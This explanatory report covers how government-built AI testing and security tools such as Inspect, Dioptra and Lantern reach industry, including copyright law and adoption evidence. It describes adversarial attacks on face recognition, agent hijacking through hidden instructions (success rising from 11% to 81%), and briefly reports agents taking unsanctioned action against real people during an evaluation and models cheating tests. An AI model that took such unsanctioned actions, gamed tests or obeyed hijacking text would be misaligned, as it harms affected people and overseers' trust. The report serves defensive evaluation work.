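# Getting government-developed AI safety and security tools into industry use

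## The tools, the institutions and what counts as adoption

Governments pay for a good deal of software that tests AI models, attacks them to find weaknesses, or protects them from attack. Public laboratories build some of it, and companies and universities build some with public funding. Much of it would also be useful to developers (the companies that train AI models) and deployers (the companies that put someone else's model into a product or service).

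Technology transfer means moving technology, knowledge or expertise from the organisation that developed it to others who will use it or develop it further. American government laboratories have done this for decades. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, for instance, developed a type of lithium-ion battery that some hybrid and electric cars now use. That example comes from *Improved Performance Planning Could Strengthen Technology Transfer* (2021), an audit of the Energy Department by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. AI tools differ from batteries in some awkward ways, most obviously that certain tests lose their value once AI models have been trained on the questions.

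### Five kinds of tool

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluation software gives the model tasks, collects its answers and scores them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released one such program, Inspect, in April 2024 under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Inspect can hold a long exchange with a model and have a second model grade the results. NIST, the US standards institute, has its own platform, Dioptra.

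The software needs a set of questions, called a test set. One recent example is DualChem, which Scale AI built with CAISSI, the AI testing centre at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions, many about procedures that could yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. When a model flagged a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered it anyway.

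Scale treats DualChem as a held-out test set, so developers do not get the questions and cannot train on them. NIST seems to follow the same principle in its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Other test sets are public, including dozens that UK AISI released in November 2024 as a collection for Inspect.

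Red-teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Lantern, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a red-teaming tool for adversarial attacks. These are changes to a model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that make the model produce a wrong output. Researchers usually rate such an attack by running it on a large set of images and counting how many fool the model. Young, Brogan and colleagues point out in *Lantern* (2025) that a real attacker has no reason to work this way. Someone who wants to stop a face-recognition system from matching a particular photograph will keep adjusting that photograph until the system fails to match it and the change is invisible.

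Lantern lets a tester work the same way. The tester picks a model, uploads an image, chooses an attack and adjusts its settings, and can also draw a mask over the part of the image that the attack may alter. Lantern then shows the original, the altered version and the difference between them. In one demonstration, the Oak Ridge team ran a common attack on a face-recognition model with its default settings. When the cap on the size of the change was above 0.1, the altered face looked obviously noisy. Tuning other settings, including how the attack measures the size of a change, made the alteration subtler. The people who built the tool ran these demonstrations, and Young and colleagues report no trial with outside users.

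The testing centre at NIST, by contrast, automated the attacker. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described a search program that tries attacks, evolves better ones from the results, and so measures how much effort it takes to exploit a given model. The program responds to a complaint similar to Oak Ridge's, that standard security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

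A model-security tool protects a model, its training data or its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), or detects attacks on them. One example is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that began at IBM, with part of its funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. A foundation under the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Engineers can use it to try out defences on a model, but it also contains more than 30 ready-made attacks, and Lantern runs on top of it, so red-teaming tools and security tools overlap in practice.

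The last category is infrastructure for running tests safely. Many current models work as agents, which take actions on a computer instead of only producing text. An agent being tested for hacking skills needs to work in a sealed environment, or sandbox, and UK AISI published its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit for this purpose in August 2025. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. It has since changed the security of its testing and says that work remains.

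### The makers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is a government-operated laboratory, so its staff are federal employees. It writes guidelines, develops measurement methods and helps industry draw up voluntary standards. Two parts of NIST do most of its outward-facing AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, and the testing centre evaluates the most capable American and foreign models, including how well they resist attack.

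That centre has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and by April 2024 it had signed an agreement with its British counterpart to test models together. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). By late October the centre had its present name, which is the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, its job is to be industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing, make voluntary agreements with developers,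 and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

The centre is small for that job. The Associated Press reported in November that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. It still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know.

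Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are contractor-operated, according to GAO, which means the government owns the laboratory but a contractor manages it and employs the researchers. This arrangement affects who can own what the researchers write. Oak Ridge is one of the 16, and its contractor is UT-Battelle. Its Center for AI Security Research made both Lantern and Photon. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes Photon as a tool for finding AI vulnerabilities at supercomputer scale.

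DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, fund research but do not run their own laboratories. They pay companies, universities and other laboratories to do the work, usually through programmes that end after a few years, so the resulting software stays with whoever developed it.

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the main comparison. It does some of what CAISSI does, including testing new models before release, but gives away much more of its own software. In June 2026 it open-sourced parts of the research stack behind its evaluations. It later released two more open-source tools. One helps people follow what an agent did during a long test, and the other stops a test when more computing would add little.

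### Who might use the tools, and how they get there

Developers are the users who matter most for safety, since they can still change a model or hold it back. Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, usually cannot alter the model itself, but they can test it before installing it and refuse to use it. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test other organisations' models. A government tool can affect a developer through an evaluator even if the developer never runs it.

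Many of these tools also have a first audience inside government. Young and colleagues wrote Lantern for machine-learning scientists and AI security researchers in general. But when the head of the Oak Ridge centre talked about spreading Lantern and Photon, GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* listed the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA as partners. A tool could spread widely among partners like these without reaching any company.

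GAO describes five formal routes out of the Energy Department's laboratories:

- A business can take a licence, which is permission to use a government technology in its own products. An exclusive licence goes to one firm alone, sometimes for one kind of use only, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license others.
- A laboratory and an outside partner can do research together under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which is how DualChem came about.
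- A sponsor can pay a laboratory to do a piece of work for it, under what the department calls a strategic partnership project.
- Under an agreement for the commercialisation of technology, the contractor that runs a laboratory can settle terms with a company with less involvement from the department than usual.
- Outside researchers can come in and use the laboratory's equipment under a user-facility agreement.

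AI tools also reach users in other ways. Open release means the maker publishes the code or the questions for anyone to use. Restricted sharing means the maker gives a tool, or only its results, to chosen recipients. For example, NIST's agreements with leading developers provide for confidential sharing of evaluation results. Funded transition means the government pays for the work that turns a prototype into something people outside the original team can install and rely on.

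That last route exists because of the funding gap between the end of research money and the start of private investment, often called the "valley of death". A research grant pays for showing that an idea works but rarely for much afterwards, and GAO found that the Energy Department has little money to carry research past its original scope. Companies are reluctant to invest in a technology that hasn't been proved with a prototype or performance data, so a promising project can stall. The size of the gap depends on the field, the maturity of the technology and what industry partners are willing to pay, and it changes over time. For software, the unfunded work tends to be documentation, bug fixes and support for new models. Lantern's money came from Oak Ridge's internal research programme, a normal way to get such a tool to a working version.

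### A scale of adoption

"Industry uses it" can mean very different things. It helps to separate four levels:

1. Downloaded. Somebody outside the organisation that made the tool has fetched a copy.
2. Tried. Somebody has run it at least once on a model they care about. A published result or a detailed bug report is decent evidence.
3. Used routinely. The tool is part of a standing process, so that each new model or version goes through it without anyone having to argue for it.
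4. Used in release decisions. The result can delay a model, change it or keep it from going out.

Public numbers mostly measure the first level, and they measure it poorly. A download counter records requests for a file. Automated systems often fetch the same package every time they run, so one team can produce thousands of downloads, while a company that copies the code to an internal server and uses it daily may be counted once. A patent shows that someone obtained a legal right, and a licence shows that someone has permission, which they may never use. Counts of negotiated licences also miss open-source tools, because their users don't need to negotiate a licence.

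The Energy Department has had this problem for years. In fiscal 2017 its researchers received more than 800 patents and it provided more than 3,000 licences. By 2019 its Office of Technology Transitions was collecting 79 separate measures of transfer from the laboratories. Yet officials there told GAO that outcomes are "elusive to measure" and that goals for outputs might give a false picture of the work's impact. Many laboratory representatives had similar concerns about judging their programmes by numbers alone. GAO did not accept this as a reason to set no measurable goals, and suggested using milestones where numbers don't work. The counts are of some use to laboratory staff, who treat a sudden drop in CRADAs or invention disclosures as a sign that something is going wrong. But they measure how busy the laboratory is, and provide very little information about what happens inside the companies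 that receive its technology.

Evidence that companies use a tool routinely or rely on it in release decisions has to come from the companies, or from people who have seen their processes. A developer might name a test in its published safety policy, with the score that would trigger a delay, or describe a case in which a result changed its plans. Without such evidence, even close contact between developers and government testers is ambiguous. The UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. This shows that government testers had early access, but not whether any of their results could have stopped the launch.

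The levels do not always come in order, either. If a developer downloaded a held-out test set like DualChem, that would be a failure, since the test's value depends on developers never having the questions. A developer can still adopt the result by letting someone else run the test and then acting on the score. So for some of the most sensitive tools, downloads should be close to zero, and only the fourth level is worth asking about.

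## Who owns a tool that government paid for

The choice among these routes depends first on who owns the tool. Ownership of American software depends mostly on who employed the programmer, and much less on who paid for the work. Two programs with identical code and the same federal funding can therefore have different owners, or one may have no owner.

### Four statutes written for inventions

Congress set up the present system between 1980 and 1989, mainly for patentable inventions. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 made technology transfer part of a federal laboratory's job and required laboratories to open offices to tell outsiders what the laboratories had made. GAO's *Federal Research* (2018) adds that the government must, where appropriate, transfer its technology to state and local governments and the private sector.

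The Bayh-Dole Act, from the same year, lets a company, university or non-profit keep the title to an invention it makes with federal money. The government gets a licence to use the invention for its own purposes. It also gets "march-in rights", which let it license the invention to someone else if, for example, the owner fails to bring it into use. NIST's *Return on Investment Initiative for Unleashing American Innovation* (2019), a discussion document on technology transfer, reported that no agency had ever used that power. The Act also lets agencies license inventions they own, and grant exclusive licences if they judge that to be in the public interest.

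The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 let government-operated laboratories sign CRADAs, the joint research agreements introduced above. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1990), a report on copyright and federal software, describes the terms. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay a non-federal partner. It can promise the partner a licence to any resulting invention, or ownership of it, in which case the government keeps a free licence for its own use. Federal inventors receive a share of any royalties, at least 15% under the original terms. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended CRADAs to contractor-operated laboratories such as Oak Ridge.

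None of the four gave federal agencies copyright in the software their employees write. Copyright is the right that matters for most software, because patents are a poor substitute. Federal patent attorneys told GAO that they rarely applied for software patents because the process was expensive, the outcome was uncertain, and a program could be obsolete before the patent was granted. A 2014 Supreme Court decision, *Alice v. CLS Bank*, further limited which software could be patented.

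### Section 105

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes code, and it lets the owner stop others from copying, changing or distributing that code. Section 105 of the Copyright Act withholds this right from any "work of the United States Government", which means anything a federal officer or employee prepares as part of official duties. The notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* explain that Congress meant to put all such works, published or unpublished, in the public domain. Authors Alliance's *The World’s Most Prolific Public Domain Publisher (Sec. 105)* (2026) calls the American position unique in the world.

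This makes exclusive licences very hard for a government-operated laboratory to offer. An owner can normally keep a promise of exclusivity by suing anyone else who copies the software, but the laboratory has no such right over its employees' code. It can decline to publish the code, or make each recipient sign a contract. NASA's software centre had leased 18 of its roughly 1,200 programs on restrictive terms by 1990. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and the laboratory has no copyright claim against anyone else who gets a copy.

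A company that improves the government code can copyright its own additions, but it can't stop a competitor from starting with the same code and making different additions.

Agencies have tried to get round this. Section 105 lets the government receive copyrights from others, so at least one laboratory has asked an industry partner to claim the copyright and then transfer it to the government. The National Academies' *Advancing Commercialization of Digital Products from Federal Laboratories* (2021) treats this as circumvention and cites a leading copyright treatise's doubts that courts would accept it. Some agencies have also claimed copyright abroad, since Congress did not intend section 105 to affect protection in other countries. The National Academies were sceptical of that too. A French or Japanese court would probably look to American law to decide who owned the work, and under American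 law it would have no owner.

NIST benefits from one exception, which lets the Commerce Department claim copyright in standard reference data, such as evaluated measurements of chemical properties. NIST charges for some of these databases. The exception is for data, so it would be of little use to NIST engineers who had written a program.

### One program, five authors

The table shows who would hold which rights to an automated red-teaming program like the one NIST described in March 2026, depending on which of five groups wrote it.

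| Who wrote it | Who owns the copyright | Who may license it | Is exclusivity possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST staff | Nobody, in the United States | Nobody needs a copyright licence; NIST can set contract terms for people it gives the code to | Not through copyright; possibly through a patent |
| Oak Ridge staff | The contractor, UT-Battelle, if its contract with the Energy Department allows | UT-Battelle | Yes |
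| A university on a DARPA contract | Usually the university | The university; the government may also be able to pass the code on | Yes, but the government's rights can undercut it |
| NIST and a company under a CRADA | The company owns what it wrote; the status of mixed code is unclear | The company, for its own part | For the company's part, and perhaps for the whole |
| UK civil servants | The Crown | The British government | Yes |

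Oak Ridge's researchers work for a contractor, UT-Battelle, so section 105 doesn't apply to them. But the Energy Department's contract for its Ames laboratory lets the contractor assert copyright only if it "can show that commercialization would be enhanced," according to the National Academies. That clause is a version of a standard one in the department's purchasing rules, so Oak Ridge's contract probably has a similar one. GAO found in its 2021 audit that under the department's contracts, a percentage of royalties goes to the inventors and the rest to research, education and further technology transfer.

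Contractors haven't always made much use of opportunities to copyright government-funded software. In 1988 the Energy Department created a procedure for contractors that wanted to copyright commercially promising software. By 1990 it had received about ten requests. Attorneys for the contractors at four laboratories told GAO that the contractors had refused to adopt the new policy because the disadvantages outweighed the advantages. At a fifth laboratory, which did adopt it, the attorney said the laboratory had applied only three times because of the paperwork.

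Still, the difference exists even within the Energy Department. Its one government-operated laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, employs federal researchers. If they wrote the red-teaming program, it would be in the public domain. A department official told the National Academies that this was "a real challenge" for the laboratory, particularly with software.

The university's position depends on its contract. Under the defence rule that GAO described in 1990, a contractor could normally copyright what it developed, and the government received a licence. If the government had paid for all of the software, it typically got "unlimited rights", which in effect let it share the code with others. DARPA could therefore give away the red-teaming program even after the university had sold an exclusive licence to it. The details of defence contracts have since changed, but federal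 law still uses the term "unlimited rights", and a company should ask about these rights before it pays for exclusivity. At civilian agencies in 1990, contractors generally needed permission to claim copyright in software, but once they had it, the government's licence did not include the right to distribute the program to the public.

Ownership is least certain under a CRADA. The company clearly owns the code that its own staff write, but sources differ on what happens when that code is mixed with NIST's. According to the National Academies, the outside partner alone holds the copyright in a joint work, and the federal side has no rights in it. NIST, however, describes a system in which partners must exclude the portions that federal employees wrote. Agency officials told GAO in 1990 that lawyers had to settle the question case by case.

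A program for cotton farmers shows how long that can take. Agriculture Department researchers and two universities, Mississippi State and Clemson, spent more than ten years developing Gossym-COMAX, which advised farmers on when to irrigate and fertilise. Nobody was sure whether the partners could copyright it. At first they distributed it only through Mississippi State's extension service, and some other states resisted it because they associated it with Mississippi. In February 1989 the two universities registered a copyright. The department supported them, arguing that the contributions were so intermingled that no separate federal part existed. A software company was interested if it could have an exclusive licence, but a year later the partners still hadn't decided how to market the program.

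British law is simpler. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the Crown owns the copyright in work that civil servants produce in the course of their duties. In practice the government manages the right and can give the software away, charge for it or license it to one firm, so Crown copyright need not make a tool harder to get. UK AISI gives Inspect away, but as an owner it can set conditions. NIST also publishes the source code of its testing platform, Dioptra, and NIST's catalogue entry directs users to its licence statement. For any part that federal employees wrote, though, NIST could not use American copyright to enforce conditions such as giving credit or publishing changes.

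### Should federal employees' software have an owner?

American officials have argued since the 1980s about who owns software that government paid for. For its 1990 report, GAO interviewed officials at seven agencies that accounted for about 90% of research funding at government-operated laboratories. They said most of their software was specialised scientific code that already reached the people who needed it. The argument was about software with wider commercial uses, which officials at four agencies conservatively put at 10% of the total. Officials at six of the seven agencies believed the lack of copyright had held this software back significantly, though they could not say by how much. The exception was the Energy Department, where contractors wrote nearly all the research software.

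The case for copyright is that finishing a program costs money. A laboratory's version may work well enough for the people who wrote it, but a company has to debug it, write manuals, train customers and answer their questions. An executive at Control Data, a computer company, told GAO that a competitor could take the same public code, change very little and sell it at a lower price. Control Data would want exclusive rights before investing, unless it knew demand was large.

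The joint agreements seemed to support this. The National Institutes of Health had signed about 130 CRADAs and was still negotiating its first with a major software component. The Agricultural Research Service had signed or was negotiating about 140, and none focused on software. But 9 of the Army Corps of Engineers' 26 agreements were for software, under the same copyright law. The Corps had recently gained authority to pay up to half the cost of approved projects, which GAO thought was part of the attraction. The Corps' attorneys still complained about section 105, but the comparison suggests that money can make up for some of the missing exclusivity.

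The examples of failed transfers in GAO's *Copyright Law Constrains Commercialization of Some Federal Software* are less clear-cut than the title. In one, a small Colorado company turned down a program that helped dermatologists choose treatments. The company cited the lack of copyright, but it also thought dermatologists weren't ready to use the software, which was an early version that needed much more work. Copyright would not have fixed either of those other problems. GAO also spoke to executives from only two businesses that had considered commercialising federal software, so most of its evidence came from officials who wanted the new power.

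One argument for the public domain, made by a manager at an Environmental Protection Agency laboratory, is that an exclusive licence makes users pay again for a program they already funded as taxpayers. Public-domain code is also available to every firm that wants to build on it, and those firms can copyright what they add. A former NASA employee did this with a database program that Boeing had developed for the agency. The National Academies report that the resulting product line, R:BASE, became one of the world's best-selling database systems. Some federal researchers also worried that colleagues would stop sharing code if it might be worth money.

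Public-domain status doesn't always keep software free in practice. The National Cancer Institute gave medical schools a program for diagnosing cancer. A company modified it, copyrighted the modified version and threatened to sue the schools unless they bought licences. An attorney at the National Institutes of Health told GAO that the schools could not easily prove they were using the original, and that the agency lacked the resources to challenge such companies.

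For safety tools, control over altered versions may be a better reason for copyright than exclusivity. In 1990 NIST's director worried that a company could get Hazard I, a program that predicted how fire would spread through a building, from a government distributor and sell it to someone who didn't understand it, and that people could be hurt. Similarly, a vendor might remove the hardest attacks from a red-teaming program and sell the rest as a government-designed test. An agency can protect the program's name with a trademark, but the vendor could still sell the weakened code under another name. Exclusivity is often undesirable for an evaluation, because the results are most useful when many developers take the same test.

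GAO suggested that Congress consider letting agencies copyright and license software that needed more investment, either generally or only under CRADAs. Representative Constance Morella introduced three bills between 1990 and 1992 that took the CRADA-only approach, and all died in committee. GAO eventually closed its suggestions as "not implemented".

NIST reopened the question in its 2019 paper, which reported complaints from people involved in technology transfer that section 105 constrained the commercial use of software from government-operated laboratories. The University of Colorado Boulder, for example, pointed out that when a university and a federal laboratory write a program together, the university can license its copyright but the laboratory has none to license. Other agencies had not formally cleared the paper, and NIST acknowledged that opinions varied. The Electronic Frontier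 Foundation, a digital-rights group, was among those who objected to the draft (Library Copyright Alliance, *EFF and LCA Submit Response to NIST’s Green Paper Draft*, 2019). NIST itself gave one of the better counter-arguments to the complaints, which is that the main purpose of an open-source licence is to let people reuse code, and they can already reuse code that has no copyright.

NIST then commissioned an estimate of what a change would be worth. Leech and Scott (2021), in *Prospective Economic Impacts of Allowing Government-Operated Federal Laboratories to Assert Copyright Protection*, surveyed both kinds of laboratory, though only a fairly small group gave usable forecasts. Respondents at government-operated laboratories expected to license almost 60 times as many software products each year if they could copyright them. They were then earning an average of $2,645 a year from software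 licences, compared with about $83,000 at contractor-operated laboratories.

Across all federal agencies, Leech and Scott projected $86 million a year in licence revenue and $295 million in extra costs, though they considered the cost figure an overestimate. They argued that a potential $4.3 billion a year in higher productivity would far exceed both. The productivity figure deserves little weight as an estimate of copyright's effect, because the calculation doesn't depend on how much additional software would be released as a result of copyright. They multiplied one year's growth in the US economy by the share they attributed to software, then by federal agencies' share of software employment. They also expected the proportion of federal software in the public domain to fall by 30%, and acknowledged that some users could lose out.

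The National Academies were more cautious in the same year. They thought that a limited exception for software "would not be extraordinary" and that some firms might need exclusive rights before investing. But they wanted more data before a final conclusion, and advised keeping any exclusive licences short because software changes quickly. Congress has not adopted a general exception for software, so a program NIST's staff write today has the same status as one they wrote in 1990.

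### Sharing code inside government

In December 2024, the U.S. Congress passed the *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), usually called the SHARE IT Act, which requires federal agencies to share custom software that federal employees or paid contractors write. Agencies must keep the code in at least one repository and give federal employees access. In their contracts for custom software, they must also obtain enough rights for the whole government to use and modify the code.

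The SHARE IT Act does not require agencies to give their code to industry. It lets each agency choose whether the repository is public or private, according to JD Supra's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code*. An agency could put an automated red-teaming program in a private repository, let every federal department use it, and comply with the law without showing the code to OpenAI or Anthropic.

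Companies do get some information, because agencies must publish metadata about their code, including whether a contractor produced it and a link to the repository where they have shared it. A developer could learn from this that a tool exists and then ask for a copy. But there are large gaps. The Act leaves out code that is "solely exploratory or disposable", which might describe some research prototypes. It also leaves out code that an intelligence agency develops, and work under older contracts. Congress provided no extra money, including for documenting the prototypes that agencies share. GAO must report by 23 December 2026 on how the Act is working.

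### When the owner can't release it

Ownership determines who can give permission to use a program, but other laws may forbid anyone to share it, even if nobody owns the code. Under section 105, a classified program written by a federal employee has no copyright protection, but the employee still can't publish it because secrecy rules apply separately.

Export controls work in a similar way. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with possible military uses, among other things, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology. The SHARE IT Act lets an agency withhold code even from the rest of the government if either set of rules prohibits sharing it. Private owners have to obey these rules too. Even if UT-Battelle owned the red-teaming program and had a willing customer, it might need government approval to send the program abroad. A developer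 with offices in several countries might pay for an exclusive licence and find that some of its own engineers couldn't use the tool.

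## Open-source release and the record of Inspect and Dioptra

Open release is the simplest way to get a tool out of government if no law or secrecy rule prevents it. The agency that made the tool does not have to find a customer or negotiate terms, but it gives up most of its control over the tool and may never learn who uses it.

UK AISI announced Inspect, its open-source AI testing software, in May 2024, and NIST in the United States released the first full version of Dioptra, its own open-source testing software, that July. Several organisations outside the British government now use Inspect routinely. There is much less public evidence of Dioptra's use, even though NIST had been developing it in the open for longer.

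### How open release works

To release a tool as open source, its maker first publishes the code under a licence. Inspect has the MIT licence, which lets people sell the software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. The licence doesn't require a company to publish its own changes, which matters to developers who would rather not show competitors how they test their models.

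Then somebody outside has to try the tool. There is no fee, but it takes staff time, and an organisation that already has its own software may have to rewrite all its tests. A serious trial can take months.

People who keep using a program usually want features it lacks. If the code is open, they can write those features themselves and release them as a separate package or offer them to the original project. For example, comparing results across many Inspect runs used to require custom scripts. *Extending Inspect Framework Integrating Weights and Biases* describes an add-on that sends the results to a commercial tracking service, where users can search and filter them.

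Finally, if enough people write their tests in the same format, one team can run another team's test without rewriting it and check whether it gets the same result. The British government wanted this from the beginning. Its announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), said the release would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world".

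### Inside an Inspect evaluation

An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation has a small example that tests whether a model gives good security advice.

- **Dataset.** This is a table of questions and reference answers. One question asks how to store passwords for a login system. The reference answer recommends a strong hashing algorithm with salt, which scrambles passwords so that a thief can't easily recover them.
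- **Solver.** This is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. Here it tells the model to reply briefly, as a security expert, and then sends the question.
- **Scorer.** A good answer could use many different wordings, so matching the text exactly wouldn't work. The scorer asks a language model whether the reply agrees with the reference answer.

The tester runs all this with one command that names the test and the model. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, so the tester can run the same test on a competitor's product by changing only the model's name. Inspect also writes a log, which the tester can open in a viewer to read individual answers.

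Tests of agents have the same parts, but the solver is more complicated. In another of the institute's examples, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a Linux computer. The model chooses a command, Inspect runs it, and the model receives the result before choosing the next one. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the model's answer. The model gets three attempts, with a limit of 30 messages.

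Inspect runs the commands in a sandbox, in this case a Docker container, a common way to isolate software. The logs are especially useful here because, when a model fails, the score alone doesn't show whether it is bad at hacking or somebody configured its tools badly.

### From one program to a shared collection

UK AISI created Inspect's code repository in November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. JJ Allaire, who had worked on the open-source programs RStudio and Quarto, led the development. The government announced the release on 10 May 2024, after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, cleared it. It described Inspect as the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to go into wider use. That claim is debatable because an early version of Dioptra was already available.

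*UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* (Allaire, 2024) gave trust as one of the main reasons for open release, because independent researchers could check the institute's methods. By the end of October 2024, 596 people had starred the repository (roughly like bookmarking it), and there were 108 forks, or copies that people can modify. Like download counts, these numbers are weak evidence of use.

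In November 2024 the institute released Inspect Evals, a collection of tests it developed with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own private versions of the same benchmarks, so they duplicated each other's work and outsiders couldn't review it. Tests of agents were particularly slow to set up, and the collection let people run several of them with a single command. By then more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect itself, including staff at other government institutes and at leading developers, whom Allaire did not name.

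The collection grew from dozens of tests at its launch to over 90 by September 2025 and over 200 by June 2026, but its quality was uneven. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from the team that maintained the collection, summarises detailed feedback from six staff at UK AISI and two at its American counterpart. Users didn't fully trust the tests and spent time checking them. Some tests crashed, and others failed without anyone noticing, for instance because a model had found a way to cheat. Arcadia Impact had a reason to stress these problems because it was asking for money to fix them, but as the maintainer it also had a reason to make the collection look good.

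Outsiders can no longer add code to the collection as freely as before. Generality Labs, the non-profit that now maintains it, accepts code only from approved contributors, according to its latest description, *Inspect Evals* (2026). Anyone else can list a test in a public register and host the code themselves.

On 18 June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the infrastructure around a test as well as the test itself. UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides this into five layers:

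1. Evaluate: the testing framework, which is Inspect.
2. Isolate: containment that suits the risk of the test.
3. Connect: a link to model providers that records requests and controls spending.
4. Run: the computers, data and other resources that researchers work with.
5. Scale: supercomputing for the largest models whose weights are public.

The institute says most teams build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. It offers the playbook partly as a design for organisations that want to build their own equivalent of UK AISI, and links to open code where it exists. Large developers presumably have most of these systems already, so the playbook is probably more useful to new evaluators, other governments and deployers that are starting to test models seriously.

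By the time the playbook came out, Inspect had more than 240 contributors.

### Evaluators and government testers

The best evidence of routine use comes from independent evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced in November 2024 that it would build all its new evaluations on Inspect and retire its own software. It had spent about a year developing that software and had used it to run tens of thousands of test samples. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also lists the arguments against switching. Apollo expected to have less control over the design and to wait longer for new features, and it thought moving its old tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs.

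Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into its partners' formats, and hoped everyone would settle on Inspect. A three-month trial convinced Apollo that Inspect could handle its work. Inspect's developers seem to have mattered as much as the software. They often answered complex questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

UK AISI later made this decision sound a little simpler than it was. When it announced the playbook, it wrote that Apollo had cited features that would have taken Apollo months to build, specifically secure sandboxes and tools for looking inside models. Apollo's original post says it *expected* Inspect to add those features. So Apollo was partly counting on the British team to add them and to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

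METR had also built its own tool, Vivaria, in 2023. METR is now winding down Vivaria's development, and the *Vivaria* documentation recommends Inspect for new projects. METR has built an open-source platform on Inspect for running larger tests in the cloud, and it contributes code to Inspect. Both Apollo and METR are clearly at the third level of adoption, routine use.

CAISI, the American testing centre, used Inspect for its work on agent hijacking, published in January 2025 when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, file or website that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. CAISI started with AgentDojo, an open-source test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs, connecting AgentDojo to Inspect and adding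 more dangerous tasks, such as getting the agent to download and run a malicious program.

In tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks against this particular model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside for testing.

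The centre published its code, and U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* reports that the original project accepted most of the bug fixes. UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* explains that the British collection now includes the American extension. AgentDojo, a Swiss test, therefore reached the British collection through an American agency, and its open licence meant that nobody had to negotiate permission. Arcadia Impact quotes Michael Schmatz of UK AISI as saying that the American centre also based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. This is at least the second level of adoption, and detailed feedback from two of the centre's staff suggests that they used the collection regularly.

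### Comparable results

A model's score on a test depends partly on the prompt, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. If two organisations write their own versions of a test and get different scores, the difference may come from their software. Using the same code removes some of that uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute made this argument when it introduced Inspect Cyber, an Inspect extension for hacking tests. It said that without a standard, results were hard to reproduce and people wasted time on setup code instead of designing better tests.

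METR's change of software provides a rare measurement of how much this matters. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it reported results for five models on the same tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
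|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

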